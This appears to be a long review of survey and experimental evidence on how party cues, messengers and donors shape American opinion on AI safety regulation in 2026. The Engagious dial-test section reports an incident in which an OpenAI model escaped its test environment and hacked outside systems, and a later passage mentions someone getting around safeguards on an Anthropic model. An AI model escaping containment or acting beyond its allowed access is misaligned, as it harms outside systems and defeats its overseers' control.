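Barber and Pope (2023) found the same result in a second study, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, which surveyed 978 people on 20 issues around the 2018 midterms. They scored support for the liberal position as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0. Hearing that Trump held the liberal position raised Republicans' average score by 0.32 on issues they didn't care about at all, and by 0.22 on issues they cared about very much. If everyone who moved had switched from opposition to support, those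 shifts would equal 16 and 11 Republicans in every 100.

Caring about an issue therefore cut Trump's influence by about 30% when he took the liberal side, though the margins of error are wide and the true figure could be quite different. When he took the conservative side, caring increased his influence. Republicans who didn't care about an issue barely moved, while those who cared a great deal moved by 0.18 towards his position. When people care about an issue, they seem to resist a leader who goes against the party's usual line and to follow him more readily when he agrees with it. Growing public concern about AI may therefore weaken the effect of some cues and strengthen that of others. Republicans often criticise regulation in general, so those worried about AI won't necessarily ignore a Republican president who attacks AI regulation.

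Naming an opponent can also have a large effect on support for a policy. A poll during Obama's presidency found that 60% of Republicans favoured a way for illegal immigrants already in the country to become citizens, but only 39% did when the question called it Obama's proposal, according to the advocacy group America's Voice. Support among all voters fell from 70% to 59%. The Daily Beast's *The Obama Brand* appears to describe the same poll, which it credits to The Washington Post. It says the pollsters asked about the proposal in general terms, then asked again after revealing Obama's position. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because people who hear two versions of a question may guess what the pollster is looking for. Few names in American politics were better known than Obama's, so 21 points is probably near the upper end of the effect any name could have.

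### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that Democrats and Republicans are equal in number and that 75% of each party supports mandatory testing of AI models. After a prominent Democrat endorses testing, Republican support falls by 10 points and Democratic support rises by 3.

| | Republicans | Democrats | Total | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the endorsement | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
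| After the endorsement | 65% | 78% | 71.5% | 13 |
| After a Republican co-endorser halves the Republican loss | 70% | 78% | 74% | 8 |

Total support falls by only 3.5 points, and almost two thirds of Republicans still favour testing, so a Republican senator could vote for it without defying most of his party's voters. The same endorsement could do more damage to a less popular policy. If support had started at 55% in both parties, it would have fallen to 51.5% overall but 45% among Republicans, and the senator would be voting against the majority of his party's voters.

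The endorsement's net effect also depends on the mix of Democrats and Republicans in the electorate. With these effects, it lowers total support wherever Republicans make up more than 3 in 13 voters, or about 23%. It would help in a very Democratic city, but in a state where 60% of voters are Republicans it would cut support from 75% to 70.2%. An advocate who tests a messenger on voters in Manhattan could easily pick someone who reduces support in the states whose senators she needs.

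### What people know about the policy

A party cue has less influence when people know what a policy would do. *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock 2011) tested this with news articles about health care, in two experiments on 2,473 and 3,713 American adults. Ten of an article's 16 paragraphs described the policy. Bullock independently varied whether the policy expanded or reduced benefits and which party supported it. Changing the policy moved people's attitudes by 21–28%, two to three times as much as reversing the parties' positions, which moved them by 9–11%.

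That is encouraging for supporters of a good bill, but few voters will read ten paragraphs about one. Bullock notes that people rarely have even a little information about policies. His subjects also read about a large change. If the two versions of the policy had differed only slightly, the policy's effect would probably have been smaller and the parties' effect might have dominated.

More recently, Tappin and McKay (2026) ran two large experiments on American adults, described in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*. They gave some participants facts about policies and made others think harder. The facts reduced the influence of party cues, but effortful thinking alone did not. The size of the reduction depended on the issue, according to *Policy over party*, published by the NOMIS Foundation, which supports McKay's work. The foundation adds that some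 people may have used the facts to judge the policy, while others may have searched them for hints about which position suited their group.

The influence of party cues also depends on whether people can tell which side of an issue is liberal. In an experiment described by LSE (2019), Democrats had trouble picking out the more liberal side of a tax policy, and Republicans had similar trouble with a preschool policy. Both groups recognised that cutting unemployment benefits was conservative, and party cues had less influence on that issue. When a policy was new to people, explaining its consequences could counteract partisan bias.

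AI safety is probably more like the tax policy. Few voters have a settled view on whether developers should have to let outsiders test their models. A Republican can support state AI laws because he favours states' rights or oppose them because he dislikes regulation. When voters can't work out the conservative position, they have more reason to look at who is on each side. This makes it easy to sway opinion on AI by naming a bill's supporters or opponents, but a clear account of what the bill requires could also do more good than it would on abortion or guns.

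### Speakers who go against their party

When Trump endorsed a liberal policy, Republicans heard something unexpected from their own leader. Advocates hope for a similar effect when a Republican warns about AI. Climate change is the closest comparison because the Republican position is well known and some Republicans have publicly rejected it.

Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, gave people accurate information about the scientific consensus and varied its source. Corrections from Republicans, who were speaking against their party's apparent interest, did the most to bring people's views into line with the science. This fits the principle that claims against a speaker's interest deserve more credence.

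*Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (Goldberg et al., 2021) tested the idea in a field experiment. A month-long campaign showed online videos to Republicans in two competitive congressional districts, with speakers including a retired Air Force general and a former Republican congressman. In a sample of 1,600 people, the videos increased by several percentage points Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, harmful and caused by humans. This effect is smaller than some found in surveys, but these people saw the videos among everything else on their screens and could ignore them.

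The campaign shows that the speakers and their message had an effect in combination, but not how much of it came from the speakers. Measuring that would require giving the same script to a Democrat and comparing the results. The campaign's outcome was also belief in a problem, not support for a law.

Surprise can also make people scrutinize a message more closely, which helps only advocates whose claims are sound. *How partisan loyalty affects our ability to spot false claims* (Petrova, 2026) reports two experiments in which people read political stories that contradicted what they expected from a news outlet. They thought harder about those stories and were better at spotting false statements. If the same applies to individual speakers, a conservative who warns about AI may get a closer hearing than a liberal would, but an exaggerated statistic would also be more likely to hurt him.

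Barber and Pope cite Agadjanian (2020), who found that party cues lose some of their force when people hear conflicting messages from within the same party. A surprising endorsement from a Republican such as Senator Josh Hawley could therefore help an AI bill even among Republicans who don't follow him, by making it less obvious what a Republican is supposed to think.

### What a funder's name adds

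A message can name the group that paid for it, name that group's donors, or show that a handful of rich people supplied most of the funds. American advertisements usually name the group. Super PAC filings name the donors, and a reporter can use them to work out how concentrated the funding was.

Voters learn very little from a group's name alone, and that can suit the group. In *Attacks without Consequence?* (2015), Dowling and Wichowsky ran three experiments in which people saw the same negative advertisement with different sponsors. A candidate did better when a party or, especially, an outside group sponsored the attack than when he sponsored it himself. Dowling and Wichowsky thought the most likely explanation was that many voters don't connect the candidate with a group's advertisement, so he escapes the blame for it. For example, a Manhattan voter who saw the name "Think Big" at the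 end of an attack on Alex Bores could not have guessed that AI investors were paying.

In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Ridout, Franz and Fowler found that attacks by unknown groups worked better than the same attacks by candidates, but that telling people about a group's donors made the two about equally effective. An earlier experiment by Dowling and Wichowsky, *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), also gave some evidence that people discount an advertisement once they know about the financial interests behind it, though the effect depended on how they received the information. This makes sense, since a sentence explaining what the donors want is much easier to understand than a list of five unfamiliar names in small print.

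A list of names can also hide how concentrated the money is. A committee with 500 donors might get 95% of its money from two of them, and a voter who saw only the list would think it had broad support. An experiment could measure the effect of concentration by keeping the donors' party the same and changing only their number. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a story about Dustin Moskovitz works because he gives to Democrats, because he is a billionaire, or because so much of the money is his.

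Wealthy backers may reduce support for a policy in both parties, as the poll about AI super PACs suggested. Three survey experiments in Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* make this more plausible. Robison told some people that a party had taken its position because of lobbying by interest groups and campaign donors. The party's supporters then followed its cue significantly less than when they heard only the endorsement.

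In the worked example, a story like this would mainly threaten the 3 points that the endorser gained among Democrats. If Democrats decided that their senator was doing a donor's bidding, those points could disappear without the policy regaining the 10 it lost among Republicans. Total support would fall to 70%, and the party gap would shrink from 13 points to 10. The smaller gap would then mean that exposure had hurt the policy with both parties, not that the policy had become less partisan.

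### How much an attack on a source can take away

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) gives the most precise recent estimate of how much an attack on a source, in this case a chatbot, can reduce its persuasiveness. The study recruited Americans in December 2025 and January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It analysed 2,144 people who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with a version of ChatGPT instructed to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

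Before the conversation, DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly assigned people to one of four groups. The first saw no warning. The second read that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. The third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party, so Republicans read about progressive websites and Democrats about conservative ones. The fourth read the same warning plus facts about OpenAI's Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

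Republicans and Democrats were given different facts about Altman, all of them true. Republicans learned that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had criticised the Democratic Party. Donating to both parties may therefore not protect a funder from either, because opponents can tell each party's supporters about the donations to the other.

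People who saw no warning lowered their agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale. Those who read the full warning about Altman lowered theirs by 0.86 points, so the warning cut ChatGPT's persuasion by 28%, with a plausible range of 16–40%. The share who completely gave up their mistaken belief fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. Responses did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, or between strong and weak partisans.

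The 28% is the share of a message's persuasive effect that is lost after an attack, not a 28-point drop in support for the policy. If a message would normally raise support by 5 points, losing 28% of that effect would leave a gain of 3.6 points. ChatGPT still persuaded many people who had just read that it was biased against them.

The general warning about bias had almost no effect. The warning about the other party that didn't mention Altman cut persuasion by 23%. The version that added Altman's donations, his remarks and the photograph cut it by 28%, but the difference between the two groups was only 0.07 points on the scale and could easily be chance. Most of the reduction came from the claim that the source was on the other side, and the details about money seem to have added little. If AI safety is similar, calling a group left-wing may discredit it nearly as much as tracing its grants,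 at least among people who believe the label.

The transcripts suggest that the warning worked by prompting people to argue with the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected that some people might stop paying attention or brush the chatbot off, but they found little sign of either. People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. Another AI model measured the arguing by comparing transcripts in pairs, so this evidence is less direct than the change in beliefs. Still, it suggests that suspicious people keep listening, and that a messenger who can answer their objections may recover some of the persuasive effect lost to suspicion.

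People who read the full warning also became less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again, and trusted chatbots in general slightly less. An attack on one messenger may therefore reduce trust in later messengers that people see as similar. A conservative safety group could lose some credibility from an attack on Anthropic, even if the group has never taken the company's money.

### How far the results apply to AI safety

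People in a survey are shown the cue, but real audiences often miss it. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that learning a donor's name lowers Republicans' support for a bill by 10 points, but only one Republican in ten learns it. Overall Republican support would then fall by one point. This may be the largest reason to expect smaller effects among voters than in surveys, though probably not in Congress.

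Most of the experiments also measured people's views soon after showing them a name. Participants who used ChatGPT answered as soon as the conversation ended. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* cites research in which newspaper editorials kept about half their effect after a month. If party cues fade at a similar rate, one story in September would matter much less by the time a bill came to a vote in the spring. However, opponents can repeat the story, and a president can reach the whole country with it.

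Conflicting cues also make people's responses harder to predict. Participants in Nicholson's experiment heard about one candidate's position at a time, but in September 2026 a Republican could hear Trump call fears of AI a hoax, Elon Musk back a slowdown and Steve Bannon demand stronger oversight, all within about a week. Agadjanian's work suggests that such disagreement weakens each one's influence. The net effect would depend on whom each person heard and trusted, which an experiment that tests only one name can't show.

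If Republican politicians stop disagreeing and unite behind Trump's position, party cues could become stronger. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) ran experiments on two policy issues and varied how far apart the parties appeared to be. When the parties seemed polarised, party endorsements influenced people's opinions more and substantive arguments influenced them less. People also became more confident in the opinions they formed this way. Explaining what model testing involves would therefore probably persuade more Republicans now than it would if the two parties settled into opposing positions.

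## Message tests and party gaps in opinion on AI

Few researchers have tested messages about AI safety itself. The most suggestive test comes from Engagious, a focus group firm. In the summer of 2026 it held two rounds of dial tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about each part.

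In the first script, used on 28 and 29 July, Engagious told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives didn't, according to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious dropped the three executives and described the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The risks now seemed plausible, though they had sounded like fearmongering in July.

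This is probably because a conservative can be alarmed by a break-in without trusting an AI executive's opinion. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and it admitted that the risks sounded like Hollywood. It also tested the two scripts on groups weeks apart, rather than on randomly chosen halves of one sample. Engagious gives no dial scores and doesn't say how many people took part. Focus groups like these can't show how many people a message would persuade, though they can help identify messages worth testing.

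Engagious doesn't say who paid for the research either. It calls the script against regulation the "opposition" script, so the client was probably campaigning for safeguards.

In the study's first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies Engagious recommends include federal testing of AI systems, incident reports and a "kill switch". Conservatives preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation". Advocates of a testing law may therefore not need to convince conservatives that AI could kill everyone, the claim that gets advocates called doomers.

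### Wording and messengers

The AI Policy Institute, a research group that favours AI safeguards, tested wording instead of speakers. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026 and asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that support was lowest, at 59%, for testing the strongest models for threats to national security, and highest, at 78%, for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. The questions covered several policies, so the range reflects preferences among policies as well as wording. The weak alternative in the mandatory standards question, which left AI users with all the responsibility for illegal activity, also raised the 78% figure.

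In this survey, 72% of each party supported mandatory safety testing before release, while 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported national-security testing. Support for the national-security version was lower in both parties, but Republicans favoured it more than Democrats did because the drop was 7 points among Republicans and 16 among Democrats. The two questions may have differed in other ways, but a message can be more popular with Republicans than with Democrats without winning more Republicans.

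The study that best compares messengers is about AI and the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) studied 2,142 Americans. Some read nothing, and the others read a short text from either a scientist or a news outlet about how AI helps or harms the environment. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive texts raised people's view of AI's environmental effect by about 21 points, and the negative ones lowered it by about 29. Support for environmental rules on AI companies moved much less, rising by about 5 points after the negative texts.

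Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the text clearly affected only one of many outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, that could easily be chance. The result suggests that advocates needn't worry much about choosing between a scientist and a reporter. But the journalists were reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had scientific authority behind them. Neither messenger belonged to a party, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to a partisan speaker such as a Democratic senator.

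In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025) named the parties but linked them to misconduct rather than to a policy. In June 2024 they recruited 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read about Democratic candidates using AI to deceive voters, some read about Republican candidates doing so, and a control group read nothing. Neither account significantly changed how favourably people saw the accused party. But Democrats who read either one became significantly more likely to support an immediate halt to powerful AI, so they seem to have reacted to the deception rather than to the party responsible.

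In a related experiment with 1,985 people, reading about deceptive uses of AI raised support for a halt from 29% to 38%. This suggests, more strongly than the dial tests do, that an account of AI causing harm can change minds without a famous person to vouch for it.

In the control group of the larger experiment, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported the halt. The sample wasn't representative, but Republicans may have been more cautious about AI than Democrats in 2024. Joe Biden was president then, and people may worry more about AI when the other party is in charge of it.

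Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, removed the speakers' names altogether. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which had publicly warned against preemption, and showed voters anonymous quotations about AI:

| Speaker (hidden from voters) | Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
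| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve life enormously | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must cut red tape to help its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

The pope came first partly because few people object to moral discernment. If Toscano and Stone had shown the names to another random group, they could have measured how much each man's reputation helped or hurt.

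### No test of a party's name on an AI bill

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied whether people hear that a Democrat, a Republican or a particular donor supports an AI bill. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether partisan donors and messengers reduce support for AI safety.

Toscano and Stone came closest to testing source cues. They told each person about one congressional candidate, randomly varying the candidate's party and position on AI, and asked whether the position would make that person more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters and Harris voters both preferred candidates who would make AI companies liable for harms to children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who would limit state AI laws, but Republican-leaning voters in Michigan and Louisiana strongly disliked them. Because the study measured support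 for the candidates and not for the policies, it doesn't show how a candidate affects support for an AI policy.

Two polls have linked AI policy to its backers in other ways. *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) reports a May 2026 Politico poll in which people were much less likely to choose a hypothetical candidate whose backers wanted looser AI rules. But the question stated what the backers wanted, so people may have been reacting to the policy and not to the money. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, told respondents in a question on preemption that Republicans wanted it in the annual defence bill and Democrats opposed it. To measure the effect of the party names, a pollster would have to ask a random half of the sample the same question without them.

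The missing experiment would need a large sample. Suppose that 75% of Republicans support a bill and that naming a donor lowers support to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, a researcher would need about 1,250 Republicans in each group. An experiment with four groups (no backer, a Democratic sponsor, a Republican sponsor and a donor) would need about 5,000. The June survey had 339 Republicans, according to AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026).

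### How far apart are the parties?

The size of the party gap depends heavily on the survey question. People who worry about AI may not want new rules, and people who want rules may not trust either party to write them.

Several surveys from 2026 can be compared. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked the same people about AI in the spring and again in the summer. The center published results in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) and, for both waves, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, gives figures from October in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Trump and AI* (2026) summarises an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. Pew Research Center asked about American leadership in AI in June.

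| Question | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | AI Policy Institute, June | 61% | 52% | 9 |
| More anxious than hopeful about AI | Navigator Research, October | 46% | 34% | 12 |
| Prefer mandatory standards to no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Put safety ahead of innovation | *Trump and AI*, September | 80% | 73% | 7 |
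| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Being the AI leader is important | Pew Research Center, June | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September | 4% | 40% | 36 |
| Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 73% | 8% | 65 |

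The rows come from different questions, so they don't form a trend. For instance, the gaps of 5 points in June and 13 in October don't show that the gap on regulation grew.

The 5-point gap could be due to chance, since the margin of error for the difference between 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans is at least 6 points. The 22-point gap is probably real, but the question's wording contributes to it. Asking whether "the government" has done too little prompts people to judge Trump's administration, which Republicans are reluctant to criticise. Republicans could also answer that the government had done about the right amount, and 31% did. Only 9% of Republicans said it had done too much, almost the same as the 8% of Democrats. Most Republicans who don't want more regulation seem content with existing regulation rather than hostile to it.

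Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, said in Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) that Republican voters mostly did not accept the idea that no regulation was best. On preemption, the AI Policy Institute found that only 20% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats would bar states from regulating AI. About half of each party would let the states act until Congress passes a law. Many in that half could probably accept a federal law that replaced state rules, if they thought it strong enough.

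The parties differ much more on questions about politicians. In Annenberg's spring survey, they differed by 24 points on whether the government had done too little and by 65 on whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. The 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight policy areas Annenberg asked about, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

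In mid-September, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy. Another 42% weren't sure, and 18% disapproved. Most Republicans wanted safety to come before innovation, and only 28% thought Trump put safety first. People without a settled view tend to be the easiest for a leader to persuade, so the unsure 42% may be the Republicans most open to Trump's attacks on AI safety, though they may also be open to a Republican who disagrees with him.

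### The race with China

The parties may disagree less about whether AI is dangerous than about how much the country should risk to make it safer. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises the September Politico poll, in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise keeping the lead, which fits Pew's 20-point gap on the importance of leadership.

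An earlier survey was more favorable to regulation. In April, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping America's lead over China, and a majority chose the rules (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Opinion may have changed by September, but the questions also differed, and people can want stricter rules without wanting AI development to slow down.

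Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that China wouldn't restrain itself if America did. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, so their objection was to America slowing down alone. Safety advocates can answer that objection more easily than a belief that the danger is invented, though reaching an agreement with China would be much harder than finding support for one.

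### Does either party own the issue?

Voters gave neither party a clear lead on AI for most of 2026. In March, 20% told NBC News that Republicans were better on AI, 19% said Democrats and 33% said neither. A New York Times/Siena poll in September put Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%, within the margin of error (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Republicans led by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30.

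A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI. The result is more striking because Rasmussen's polls are usually more favorable to Republicans than most polls are. But it used a different sample and question from the earlier poll, so it doesn't show that Republicans lost ground that week.

Many people would rather not leave AI regulation to politicians. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts from outside government and the industry, 33% a new federal agency, and 21% AI companies.

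### Before and after September

If the administration's campaign against effective altruism split public opinion by party, Republican support for AI rules should have fallen after it while Democratic support held steady or rose. Testing this would require results by party for the same question asked before and after September, and no pollster seems to have published such results. The *Trump and AI* poll is too early because it took place the week the attacks began.

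Before then, between Annenberg's February–March and June–July waves, the share saying the government had done too little rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. The gap narrowed from 24 points to 22, a change well within the margin of error. The parties did not drift apart on regulation over this period.

Republicans probably didn't turn against regulation over the year as a whole, based on a rough calculation from Navigator's results. Support for more regulation rose from 60% of all respondents in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. In October, 61% of Republicans supported it, and they made up about 45% of the sample, judging by Navigator's figures. If Republican support had fallen by 5 points since December, everyone else's would have had to rise by about 15. Democrats would then have been at about 59% in December, below Republicans at 66%, which is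 hard to believe because Annenberg found Democrats far ahead two months later. Republican support could still have risen until August and fallen in September.

Other October polls give only national figures. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports that 64% held that view in an AP-NORC survey. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters wanted new regulations and thought the Trump administration and Congress weren't taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). The White House hadn't persuaded the country as a whole that the danger was a hoax.

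More people were also paying attention to AI. Navigator found that the share of people naming it among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. This attention may help a safety bill, but it also means more voters will learn which politicians and donors support it.

A party split over AI could appear among politicians before it shows in national polls of voters. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) look for the triggers of such a split in state legislatures, using a survey of 129 legislators and debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

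### What people think of the companies

By 2026 Republicans viewed OpenAI more favorably than Democrats did, but the parties apparently differed little on Anthropic. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of America's most visible companies. Axios (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. The gap had also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, on the list for the first time, ranked 15th overall with a party gap of 1 point, according to The Washington Times (2026). These reputation scores aren't comparable with the percentages in the table above.

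Anthropic's small gap is evidence against the idea that ordinary Republicans saw it as a Democratic company. Harris published the ranking three months after Trump called the company's leaders "Leftwing nut jobs", though some respondents may have answered before hearing about it. The ranking came out before the White House memo and the attacks of September, and no later figure is available.

People may think well of Anthropic because of its product, Claude, and still ignore what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants from Congress. Conservatives in the July dial tests weren't convinced by his warnings, but the script combined them with Musk's and Altman's, so the tests didn't measure the effect of his alone.

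Democrats had become more sceptical of AI companies generally, while Republicans were much more likely to trust most of them. Money from an AI company may therefore hurt a safety group more among Democrats than among Republicans, though the attacks on Anthropic would suggest the opposite.

### Data centres

Public opinion changed most clearly on data centres. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, opposition to new ones nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Across all adults, it rose by about 12 points, with a plausible range of 7 to 17.

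In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The votes were probably held where opposition was already strong, so the result overstates national opposition. But it would have been hard to produce with Democratic votes alone. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of Republicans opposed a local data centre and 19% supported one. If only Republicans voted, and those with no preference stayed at home, these figures imply a vote of nearly three to one against.

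Many people who voted against a data centre may have had no view on testing AI models. But in the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% chose a local ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative came with safety requirements, job protections and other guardrails.

The institute also reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans would accept a data centre with guardrails. Those figures appear to come from a question whose only other option was a data centre without guardrails. When people could also choose no data centre, only 47% accepted one with guardrails.

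## Ways to change who pays and who speaks

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a safety group gains support by changing its donors or spokespeople. Several organisations have made such changes, so the evidence comes mostly from how their critics reacted.

### A new name for the largest funder

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, the same month David Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex". It was probably not responding to him, since its leaders had decided in February to look for a new name, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Many outsiders thought the organisation was the same as Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, although it had begun working with other donors.

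Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that those other donors supplied more than $200 million in 2025. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the organisation was about a tenth the size of the Gates Foundation that year, and his other comparisons imply that Gates spends $8 billion to $10 billion a year. The outside donors would then have supplied between a fifth and a quarter of Coefficient's money. But the joint projects Coefficient highlights are about lead poisoning and economic growth, so its AI grants probably depend more heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna than its grants as a whole do.

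Critics still identified Coefficient after it changed its name. The conservative Capital Research Center lists both names in its InfluenceWatch database and calls the organisation "left-of-center". The Bull Moose Project and Fox News linked Coefficient to Moskovitz in 2026. Berger admitted to Smith that the effective altruist label has "a lot of baggage", but Coefficient still funds much of the movement's infrastructure.

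The change also came with some loss of openness. The old name referred partly to the organisation's unusual transparency, which once included publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert. Coefficient says it couldn't keep that up as it grew. Its new website shows featured grants for each fund instead of one central database, and names only the donors who agree to be named. A reporter may therefore be unable to find out whether the new donors are Democrats.

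### Republicans on the board and the payroll

Anthropic has tried to show that it isn't a Democratic company. In August 2025 it formed a national security advisory council whose members include Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator from Missouri (Anthropic, 2025). In February 2026 Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined Anthropic's board. The company has also paid nearly $1 million since 2023 to two lobbying firms founded by Republicans, and it employs two firms aligned with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

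None of this prevented the break with the administration. Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude in the same month Liddell joined the board. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the government put export controls on two of Anthropic's strongest models after someone found a way around the safeguards on one of them. One director could hardly have settled a dispute over autonomous weapons, and relations might have been worse without him. Anthropic's other appointments also weakened the signal. Liddell sits on the board with Reed Hastings, a major Democratic donor. In August the company chose Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who worked in the Obama White House, as its first chief global affairs officer (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*).

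Hiring from both parties can make a company look as if it is buying influence everywhere. The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog, criticised Anthropic for hiring from the Biden administration and for paying Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with ties to Trump. Anthropic now plans to offer AI policy education to the 2028 presidential candidates of both parties "on equal terms". According to *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026), Bruce Freed, who runs the nonpartisan Center for Political Accountability, thought the aim was "shaping or staving off government regulation". "Shaping" is a fair guess, but "staving off" poorly describes a company that has asked for the government to have the power to block its releases.

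### Donors to both parties, and from the right

In April 2026 Anthropic created AnthroPAC, which employees fund with up to $5,000 each a year and which gives to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Its board is also bipartisan. But Transformer's campaign finance tracker lists $360,000 in staff gifts to AnthroPAC and about $780,000 in direct staff gifts to the campaigns of seven candidates, all Democrats. The PAC's balance can't do much for Anthropic's image if staff give about twice as much directly to Democrats as they give to the PAC.

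Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's co-founders, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee, as Shultz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*. Shultz was unimpressed because Brown's few earlier donations had not gone to Republicans and the new ones coincided with Anthropic's efforts to win over the administration.

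The timing makes the gifts weaker evidence of conviction. Still, every new Republican donor has to make a first gift, and Blackburn, who led the Senate vote against the ban on state AI laws, was a natural choice for someone who cares about AI rules. Brown also owns part of Anthropic, which is a larger weakness. His money helps rebut the charge that AI safety is a Democratic cause, but not the charge that it is a business strategy. Gifts from a conservative donor with no AI shares would help rebut both.

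Donors who give to both parties also run the risk seen in the ChatGPT experiment, that opponents will tell each party's supporters only about the gifts to the other party.

### Small donors and members

A cause can have many donors and still get most of its money from a few. Transformer's tracker lists 654 contributions from Anthropic employees, worth $5.3 million. More than half of the contributions went to AnthroPAC but made up only 7% of the money, while 12 contributions to two super PACs made up three quarters. A group that advertises its many small donors should also say what share of its money they provide.

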